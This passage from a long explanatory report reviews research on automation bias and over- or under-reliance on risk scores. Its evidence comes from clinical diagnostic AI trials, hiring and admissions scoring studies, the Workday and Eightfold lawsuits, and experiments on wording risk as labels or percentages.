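Fear of blame could add to the pressure, since an ICE officer who releases someone against the tool's advice will have to answer for it if that person commits a crime. But fear of blame can't explain why Spanish officers rarely raise a woman's risk level, which is the cautious choice. Nor can it explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city often released people despite the algorithm's recommendation to detain them, a choice that could put the judges' names in the newspaper.

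## What clinicians do with risk scores and diagnostic software

Doctors and nurses can make mistakes by acting on incorrect software output or by missing something the software failed to flag. A doctor might prescribe a blood thinner for a clot that isn't there, or send a patient home because no alert appeared. In experiments, wrong output makes even trained and experienced clinicians much less accurate. But clinicians also dismiss many alerts and give accurate predictions too little weight. Most of the experiments tested software that suggests a diagnosis, so they are only indirect evidence about scores that estimate what will happen to a patient.

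### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half were offered the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

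Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The main score covered the accuracy of the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. It averaged 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with partly wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with partly wrong advice.

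These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with flawed advice got about 62 percent of the flawed cases right, instead of about 90 percent. That is a large drop, but still a majority of those cases. Frequent overrides in bail courts are therefore compatible with the strong effect of bad advice in this trial, because people can reject wrong advice more often than not and still do much worse for having received it.

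NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Because the average effect includes physicians who never looked at the advice, the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

The trial had no group working without the model, so part of the gap may come from help that one group didn't get. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a case on her own, good advice would correct her and bad advice would not, so the gap would widen even if she ignored the bad advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the Pakistan trials, reports that language models can significantly improve diagnostic accuracy. The cases were fictitious, with no patient to examine again, and the researchers chose an error rate of one case in two. The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead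 trained physicians, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

### Experience and explanations

An earlier experiment suggested that experience offers only partial protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each one. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

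*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed each of 20 brain scans with and without software that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Some marks were false alarms, for example on harmless variations in an artery's shape.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no software | Same scans rated unremarkable, false alarm shown |
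|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The most experienced readers resisted the false aneurysm alarms, but when the mammogram suggestion was wrong, more than half of their ratings were wrong too. The difference may be due to the task or to the run of ten correct suggestions that came first. Each percentage for aneurysms is also based on only 30 readings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the mammography system was simulated and that its figures therefore don't transfer directly to practice.

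The mammography and Pakistani comparisons are both between right and wrong advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) also reports accuracy with no advice. In the study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time on their own. Predictions from a standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, the software would improve accuracy overall only if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased in this way.

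About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images showing what the model had relied on. Some should have revealed the bias because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed the biased model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy still fell to 9.1 points below the unaided level. The explanations may have recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but that gain could be due to chance. Even a gain of 7.2 points, the top of the confidence interval, would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without the software.

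Explanations may add little to the benefit clinicians get from accurate AI predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

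Clinicians may not notice when AI misleads them. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 randomized crossover study in which AI improved clinicians' accuracy overall. Nearly half of the errors they made while using it were associated with its misleading effect, but in interviews the clinicians denied having been misled.

### Flagged and unflagged scans in routine care

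Omission errors are hard to study outside an experiment, because when the software and the doctor both miss a blood clot, the record shows only that they agreed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at an American health system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays a bright orange alert with a preview of the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place in the queue, with a gray indicator.

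Radiologists agreed with the software on 97 percent of the scans it didn't flag and 84 percent of those it did. The 97 percent doesn't show that they trusted the gray indicator. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scans show a clot, and the software matches the average the researchers cite for such programs, catching 88 percent of clots and correctly clearing 86 percent of the other scans. It would leave 786 scans unflagged, 12 of them with clots. A radiologist who assumed every unflagged scan was clear without opening it would be right about 98 percent of them and miss all 12 with clots.

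The radiologists in the study diagnosed a clot in 2 to 3 percent of the unflagged scans, so they did keep looking when the software flagged nothing. Some of the patients with these diagnoses had another scan within 30 days, and in 54 percent of those later scans the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

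Under the same assumptions, the software would flag 214 scans, 126 of them wrongly. Radiologists who agreed with 84 percent of those flags would be accepting about 90 false alarms. The real software may be more accurate than average, or clots may be more common among these patients, so this arithmetic doesn't prove over-reliance. But radiologists also rejected fewer flags over time, from 30 percent in the first year to 12 percent by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say this could mean the radiologists learned which flags to trust or gradually deferred more.

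Radiologists can also agree with software equally often while using it in opposite ways. One group moved their cursor over only 8 percent of the alerts and another over 45 percent, but both agreed with 81 percent of the flags. The researchers think the first group was bypassing the software and the second was checking it closely.

Errors by diagnostic software have affected patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs.

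Two other studies of software in clinical use are more encouraging. In one, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists edited reports drafted by an AI system. Experts compared these with reports that other junior radiologists had written unaided, and at least three experts preferred the edited version in 52.7 percent of cases. At least three experts preferred the AI's unedited reports to radiologists' reports in only 30 percent of comparisons, so the editing probably improved them.

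*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial that looked for signs that physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption. That is too strong, because the notes would also look similar if physicians copied a chatbot that usually reached the same conclusions they would have reached without it.

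### Dismissed alerts and underweighted predictions

Clinicians override many routine alerts, such as drug-interaction warnings during electronic prescribing. Whether this is a fault depends on how many of the alerts are worth acting on. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients on a ward will deteriorate, and an alert goes off for 80 percent of them and 10 percent of the others. That makes 16 alerts for patients who deteriorate and 98 for patients who don't. Nurses who dismiss 98 of the 114 alerts, or 86 percent, might be dismissing only the false ones. They might also be dismissing some of the 16 real warnings because so many earlier alerts were false, and the override rate would be the same.

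Saadeh and colleagues warn that disruptive alerts can add to clinicians' fatigue, as can checks that feel like rubber-stamping. If a hospital adds alerts after a missed case, its clinicians may therefore be more likely to overlook the next real warning.

Clinicians can fail to benefit from accurate predictions even when they aren't overloaded with alerts. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimate of the probability of each disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Few of these diseases have a definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the combined judgment of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy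 on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's predictions, but not far enough given how accurate the AI was. The predictions helped when they had high confidence or the radiologist was unsure, but did harm when they had low confidence or the radiologist was confident.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because even a small move toward good information should help. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

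Suppose that one patient in ten has pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. The software detects the same shadow and also gives 25 percent. Its prediction adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 25 percent. If she counts it as separate evidence, she will triple the odds again, to 9 to 9, and arrive at 50 percent. Even if she gives it half weight, which in this kind of model means multiplying the odds by $\sqrt{3}$ instead of 3, she will arrive at 37 percent, which is still too high.

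Doctors have also failed to benefit from accurate language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may not have obtained the answers that scored so well when the researchers tested the model separately, so the result doesn't necessarily show that they distrusted it.

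An experiment on fact-checking rather than clinical work suggests why people give software too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgment and less because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, so a person can give a prediction too little weight and still check it carelessly.

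### Why clinicians follow some outputs and dismiss others

Clinicians probably ignore some tools' alerts and follow other tools' suggestions partly because the tools differ in how accurate they have been and how often they interrupt. The mammography readers received ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, while a nurse on a busy ward may hear several false alarms before a real one. Both learn from experience how much to trust the tool, which can mislead them when a wrong suggestion follows many correct ones or a real emergency follows repeated false alarms.

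It also matters whether clinicians can check the output on the spot, as they can when software marks an area on a scan but not when it gives only a number. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as they cited trusting the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. A resident who looks again and sees the overlooked finding can change the reading without deferring to the AI.

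The evidence on expertise is mixed. Experienced readers did better when given wrong suggestions in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relationship between experience and agreement with the clot software. Saadeh and colleagues argue that experts are no better protected than beginners because complacency is partly a learned habit. These findings are compatible if expertise helps radiologists recognize errors when they look for them but doesn't make them look, as everyone in an experiment already does.

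A heavier workload gives clinicians less time to check, though the effect is hard to isolate. At the health system with the clot software, the number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take some reassurance from the average time to diagnosis, which stayed at 3.6 hours, and from patients' death rates, which hardly changed. But the time to diagnosis starts with the doctor's order, so it includes waiting and is a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the scan. A few more missed clots might not noticeably change the death rate among everyone scanned.

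A doctor can reasonably follow a flag that is probably wrong when missing the disease would be much worse than treating it unnecessarily. More than 30 percent of people with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those who receive treatment. A doctor who thinks a flagged patient has only a 20 percent chance of a clot may therefore still prefer to treat. If the patient turns out to have no clot, the doctor followed a wrong flag without over-relying on it. Fear of a malpractice claim, a less admirable reason, can also lead her to treat.

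### From diagnostic suggestions to risk scores

Agarwal and colleagues come closest to testing a risk score, because their radiologists saw a probability that the patient had a disease. The mammogram category and the orange clot alert work more like risk labels. ChatGPT's advice in the Pakistan trial was a written recommendation, which could persuade physicians for reasons unrelated to a number. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation, radiology residents saw a numeric estimate next to an explicit interpretation, so the study can't isolate the effect of the number.

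The effect sizes from these experiments shouldn't be applied to scores that predict the future. The researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, and a skilled reader could in principle have spotted the errors from the image or the case notes. But no scan can show whether a patient with a 30 percent chance of deteriorating tonight will do so. A nurse can still examine the patient. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, argues that a prediction of deterioration is ready for use only when it is clear what staff should do next, such as reassess the patient at the bedside or arrange a transfer.

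Double counting probably carries over, because it can arise whenever a person and a formula use the same facts. A nurse who is already worried about a patient's low blood pressure may become more worried when she sees a high score, even if the low blood pressure raised the score. A bail judge who reads about a missed hearing in the file and then sees a high score for failure to appear can make the same mistake. Telling either of them to trust the score less would not solve the problem, because they would also give less weight to anything in the score that they hadn't already considered.

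## What employers do with candidate and employee scores

Recruiters often have too many applications to read them all, so a hiring score may decide which applicants they consider at all. Radiologists, by contrast, open every scan, even when the software has flagged nothing. The evidence is mixed on what recruiters and managers should do with the scores they see. In one experiment, people followed racially biased recommendations, but in a study of real firms, managers who more often overruled a job test made worse hires. Two undecided lawsuits in California concern the companies that supply the scores.

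### Ranking and cutoffs

A hiring score can affect applicants in two ways before anyone considers it. A cutoff rejects everyone below a set score without anyone reading their applications. Ranking puts the applications in order, and the recruiter reads from the top until she has enough people to interview. With ranking, an applicant's chances also depend on who else applied. Someone who scores 3.8 out of 5 might come fifth in a quiet week and sixtieth in a busy one, when the recruiter would stop before reaching her application.

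Suppose 500 people apply for a job, 50 of them would do it well, and the recruiter reads the 20 applications with the highest scores. The score is useful, so 40 percent of those 20 applicants would do the job well, compared with 10 percent of all applicants.

| | Strong | Not strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter reads the application | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Nobody reads it | 42 | 438 | 480 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

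Even if this recruiter never misjudges an application, she sees only 20, and only 8 of those are from strong candidates. More training, more time or a second reader would improve decisions about those 20 but wouldn't help the other 42 strong candidates, whose applications she doesn't see.

The score's mistakes may also follow a pattern she has no way to notice. If gaps in employment lower the score, people who left work to recover from an illness may all fall outside the top 20. She would then see 20 applications without gaps and have no reason to think anyone was missing.

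Her override rate would be misleading too. She rejects 12 of the 20 people the score recommended, and that 60 percent override rate makes her look very independent. But across all 500 applicants, the outcome matches the score's recommendation in 488 cases, or 98 percent.

The ranking may still be better than picking applications at random. If the recruiter has time for only 20, she should expect to find 2 strong candidates in a random selection, instead of 8 with the ranking. An employer with five jobs to fill loses little by missing the other 42. Being missed harms those applicants, and the harm grows if every employer they try uses a similar score.

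Employers also score people who already work for them, as Houston's schools did with their teachers. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a California bill that would stop employers from using AI alone to fire or discipline workers. A manager usually knows something about an employee besides the score, so she is better able to catch a mistake than a recruiter who has never seen the application.

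### When people see the score

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment from the University of Washington, tested how racially biased AI recommendations affect people's choice of job candidates. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports that participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI advice. When the advice favored one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time.

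The 90 percent figure is the maximum rate of agreement with the advice, but the equal rates without advice allow an estimate of how many choices the advice changed. If people would otherwise have split their choices evenly between two groups, the advice changed at least 40 of every 100 choices at that maximum. The equal rates also suggest that participants saw little difference in quality between the groups. If so, a single recommendation might have looked reasonable, and the bias would have been visible only across many choices.

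Real software can have this kind of bias. *BiasLab* cites a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening résumés favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of cases. That figure may not hold for newer models.

The best-known field study points toward trusting the score more. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to an earlier abstract by Hoffman and colleagues, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that didn't yet.

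In an earlier draft, Hoffman and colleagues report that testing increased the time workers stayed in the job by about 15 percent. Managers could still overrule the test, but those who did so more often ended up with worse hires than managers with similar applicant pools. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers made exceptions because they were biased, not because they knew more, and that firms could raise productivity by limiting their discretion.

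The finding is a good reason to doubt the average exception, but a weaker argument for banning exceptions. Comparing managers who make many exceptions with managers who make few doesn't show what would happen if nobody made any. A few managers may have useful information, as a few of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seemed to. Also, in the published abstract, managers only "appear to hire against test recommendations". A manager who hires a low scorer may have offered the job to a higher scorer who turned it down.

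Length of stay is also only one measure of a good hire. A manager might knowingly choose someone who will leave sooner but serve customers better. A test can predict how long people will stay and still treat one group unfairly, so the 15 percent gain doesn't rule out the kind of bias in the Washington experiment.

### A field experiment in college admissions

Selective colleges, like popular employers, have many applicants, few places and trained readers. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10 that estimated the applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. They could use the score to choose what to read first, but it did not automatically admit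 or reject anyone.

The researchers used the same method to build two models, one trained on a single year of decisions and the other on two years. The models had similar accuracy on a later round of applications, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82, but gave different scores to 73 percent of the applicants in the experiment. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw, so they could test the effect of a higher score on the same kind of applicant without deliberately giving anyone a bad score.

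Where the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, with a standard error of 0.33, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the two scores had no consistent effect either. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were "largely invariant" to which score they saw.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so a small change in percentage points can be large in proportion. The admission rate was roughly 4.0 percent with the lower score and 4.4 percent with the higher one. Given the standard error, the true effect could be about 1.1 points, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter. In a separate analysis of applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model and had a much better chance of getting in, the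 estimated effect was slightly below zero. This supports the view that the officers weren't simply following the score.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the officers used the scores overall, because every application had one. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which is why Lee and colleagues call the scores "consequential inputs". But the models had learned to predict admission decisions, so the rates would have risen in the same way even if the officers had never looked at the scores.

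### Why the three studies differ

The Washington researchers varied the quality of the advice, and biased advice made people's choices less fair. Hoffman and colleagues observed 15 firms using a test that improved retention, so managers who ignored it were often giving up useful information. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have looked careless in the Washington experiment but sensible in those firms.

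Neither study shows whether people can tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one. Testing that would require giving the same recruiters both kinds without telling them which was which. The admissions experiment doesn't answer the question either, because its two models were about equally accurate. It shows that experts can receive a score without it influencing their decisions much, at least when they also have essays, recommendation letters and an applicant's background to consider. A recruiter with a one-page résumé and 20 more to read has less information to weigh against the score.

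### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

American discrimination law covers employers and their agents, so the case against Workday depends partly on whether employers handed their decisions over to it. Judge Rita Lin held in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a software company can be an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a task that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants.

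A spreadsheet maker would not qualify as an agent, she wrote, even if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She also imagined a vendor that knowingly sold a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who bought it. If that vendor weren't liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

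Lin decided only that Mobley's claims were plausible. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so she did not find that Workday had rejected anyone. She dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it meant to discriminate, but let him continue with claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, intentionally or not.

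In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to bring the age claims as a group, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked her to approve nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday replied on November 10 by asking Judge Lin to refuse to certify the classes, which it says could include millions of applicants, and to break up the age group. She has set a hearing for March 9, 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated or whether Workday in fact acted as the employers' agent.

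The plaintiffs and Workday disagree about whether a court can decide so many applicants' claims together. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs argue that Workday applied the same screening logic for all its customers. Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that a court would therefore have to examine each job separately.

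A vendor can supply the same score to two employers, each with 500 applications. If one employer read all 500 and the other chose to read only the 20 with the highest scores, the score would have far more influence at the second.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. An applicant who receives only a rejection or silence will find it difficult to prove that he was scored. According to the company, the plaintiffs reported both outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a fair objection to treating a rejection as proof that the software was responsible. But it doesn't show that the software is harmless, since employers will turn away most applicants for a popular job whether or not the scores are fair.

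Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, so attorney-client privilege protected it. The plaintiffs will therefore have to make their case without some of the company's test results.

### The Eightfold lawsuit

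Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, over secrecy. They filed their case in a California state court in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, they allege that Eightfold collected data on more than a billion workers, scored applicants from 0 to 5 and discarded low scorers before anyone read their applications. Eightfold denies the allegations.

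The plaintiffs say the scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers credit files and background checks. If they are right, applicants are entitled to know about the reports, see them and dispute errors. The plaintiffs would have to prove only that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required steps, not that the scores were biased or even inaccurate.

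The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view in 2024, saying that algorithmic scores used in employment were likely to be consumer reports, according to Jacobs in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*. The Trump administration later withdrew that guidance. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that the law regulates whoever runs a reporting service, and that selling software to employers doesn't make a company a reporting agency.

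Much may therefore depend on where the information about each applicant came from. Eightfold says it uses what candidates and employers provide and does not scrape social media. It also says its models draw on more than a billion professional profiles. A company can train a model on other people's profiles without looking up the applicant it is scoring, and looking up the applicant seems much more like a background check.

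Mills still described the question as unresolved on October 1, 2026. If the plaintiffs win, the law could let applicants whom no recruiter ever reads about check the facts behind their scores themselves. An applicant could correct a record that left out her degree, for example, but she would have a harder time if every fact was right and the formula gave too much weight to a year out of work.

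## How the wording of a score changes the decision

Job applicants and judges have to work out what a score such as 2 out of 5 means, so most risk tools turn the number into a label, such as "high risk". Some then turn the label into a recommended action. The label strongly affects how dangerous people think someone is, but it often doesn't change their decision. A recommendation can have a separate effect. For example, bail judges in Kentucky became more lenient after a law attached recommendations to risk labels already available to them.

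### From number to word

An evaluator can report a Static-99R score as a category, as a comparison with other sexual offenders, or as the share of men with that score who offended again. Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) tested all three formats on 211 people reporting for jury duty. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarizes the experiment. Participants read a tutorial on the tool and a description of an offender whose score was either 1 or 6. They then rated how likely he was to offend again within five years, how dangerous he was, and how strongly they supported the strictest and most expensive supervision.

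When participants read a category, they rated the man with a 6 as riskier than the man with a 1. The gap was small when they read a comparison, and it almost vanished when they read a reoffending rate. The man with a 6 also seemed riskier to participants when they read a category than when they read either statistic.

The label helped readers tell a score of 1 from a score of 6, and a score is only useful if they can. The statistics seem to have worked less well partly because of what participants already believed. Nearly all of them expected the man to offend again, whatever they had read. Those who read about a low score tended to call the results unimportant and hard to understand, and Varela and colleagues suggest that people dismiss a low score because it contradicts their expectations.

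Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, tested whether labels also change verdicts. Their mock jurors took part in a simulated hearing on whether to commit a man as a "sexually violent predator", which in the United States means confining him after his prison sentence ends. An expert described the man's risk, in words or numbers, at one of four levels. Higher risk led to more votes to commit him, but only when the expert used words. Even then, the jurors did not distinguish well between the four levels and seemed to sort them into "low" and "high". They also overestimated the chance of reoffending, especially when the expert described a higher risk in words.

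Stating a reoffending rate may reduce overestimates of a defendant's risk of violence. Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, asked 155 people who had served on criminal juries about a hypothetical defendant. Those who heard only that he was "medium risk", or only what treatment he needed, severely overestimated his likelihood of violence. Participants gave lower estimates when the testimony included a reoffending rate. Visual aids and examples of base rates made no further difference.

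An expert could therefore give both a word, to separate high scores from low ones, and a number, to keep the estimate realistic. It is less clear whether that would improve decisions, since the former jurors in Batastini's experiment made similar choices about sentencing and release whichever version they had heard.

### What officials understand by "moderate risk"

People who work with risk labels also disagree about what the labels mean. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, gave 309 people from American juvenile courts a written case about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. Most of the participants were probation officers, and about 15 percent were judges or magistrates. The researchers varied Michael's race and risk label, then asked participants to estimate the chance that he would commit another crime within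 a year. They also asked what each label would mean for young people in general.

| Label | Michael, any crime | Any youth, any crime | Any youth, violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 53% or 55% (the article gives both) | 73% | 57% |

Participants took the two highest labels to mean a lower risk for Michael than in the general question, perhaps because they also considered his short record. They may also have spaced out their answers to the general question because they rated all four labels there, while each participant saw only one label for Michael.

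Individual estimates varied widely around these averages. For Michael at "low" risk, they ran from 0 to 50 percent, and at "moderate" risk from 5 to at least 80 percent. McPhee and colleagues say that officials often overestimate risk, but they found no published reoffending rates for each label, so they can't show how far off the averages are. The spread is better evidence of error, because if one officer thinks a moderate-risk boy has a 5 percent chance of reoffending and another thinks 80 percent, at least one of them is badly wrong.

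Some participants may not know what information their own tools provide. Of the 33 who said that risk reports in their area gave a percentage chance of reoffending, 18 worked in states whose tools had no such figures available.

In the second half of the case, Michael tests positive for marijuana while on probation. The label had no detectable direct effect on how likely participants were to revoke his probation and send him to a residential facility. On average, they put that likelihood at only 10.5 percent. Each extra 10 points in their estimate of his chance of reoffending went with about 2 more points in their likelihood of sending him away. But the researchers randomized the label and not the estimate, so this link could exist because officers who are more pessimistic about teenagers also punish them more.

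Many people who started the survey may not have noticed the label. The researchers excluded 221 people for failing at least one attention check, and 123 of those had missed or skipped the question about Michael's risk level. People who read risk scores in ordinary work are not screened for attention in this way.

### The case against labels

In *The case against categorical risk estimates*, Scurich (2018) argues that experts should stop using risk categories. His empirical objections are that people don't agree on how much risk "high risk" means, and that sorting a continuous estimate into categories doesn't improve its predictions. He also objects that a category hides a value judgment about how bad each kind of error is.

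Suppose two counties use the same tool, which gives a boy a 25 percent chance of a new arrest, but divide the scale differently.

| | Low | Moderate | High | Boy's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | Under 10% | 10–19% | 20% or more | High |
| County B | Under 20% | 20–39% | 40% or more | Moderate |

If officials interpret these words as McPhee's participants did in Michael's case, they will estimate his chance at about 51 percent in County A and 37 percent in County B. Both estimates are too high. An official who restricts anyone above 45 percent would restrict him only in County A. County A also gives him the same label as a boy with a 70 percent chance.

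Each county makes a value judgment when it sets its cutoff. If "high" means "risky enough to restrict", County A's cutoff of 20 percent implies that a missed offense is four times as bad as a needless restriction. County B's cutoff of 40 percent implies that it is one and a half times as bad. A juror who hears only "high risk" doesn't learn that someone has already made this choice. Scurich says the judgment isn't scientific and belongs to the jury. He compares risk categories to the yes-or-no "dangerousness predictions" that the field has since denounced.

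One argument for presenting risk as categories is that judges like them. *Communicating violence risk*, a thesis on involuntary commitment to psychiatric care, surveyed 403 judges, who rated categories as more useful evidence than probabilities or frequencies. Only 18 percent of the judges invited took part, and their preference for a format doesn't show that they understand it. Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders* (2009) states that decision-makers like the words "low", "moderate" and "high" but draw different conclusions from them.

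Many evaluators have a better reason for preferring labels. According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, they doubt that research supports exact figures and worry that the apparent precision will mislead a court. The worry is reasonable, since people with the same PSA score missed hearings at different rates in New Mexico and Multnomah County. But an expert who is unsure of a figure can give a range such as "between 20 and 30 percent", which is more informative than "moderate" without overstating the precision.

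Another possibility is to keep the labels but standardize their meaning. *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System* (Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues, 2017) sets out a common language for corrections agencies that use different tools. Under this system, the two counties would have to give the boy the same label. *A Principled Approach to the Construction of Risk Assessment Categories* (Kroner, Lowder and Morrison, 2020) argues that placing people consistently across tools will improve communication, and reports that the system puts people in appropriate levels. That finding concerns only how people are sorted, and a judge could still misunderstand a label that every tool assigned correctly.

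Not every tool can use all five standard risk levels. *Improving our Risk Communication* applied them to BARR-2002R, which predicts general reoffending, using data on 2,390 people. The scores matched four levels reasonably well, but none corresponded to the highest. A common standard helps here, because without one the tool's highest-scoring group would probably have been called "very high risk" simply for being at the top.

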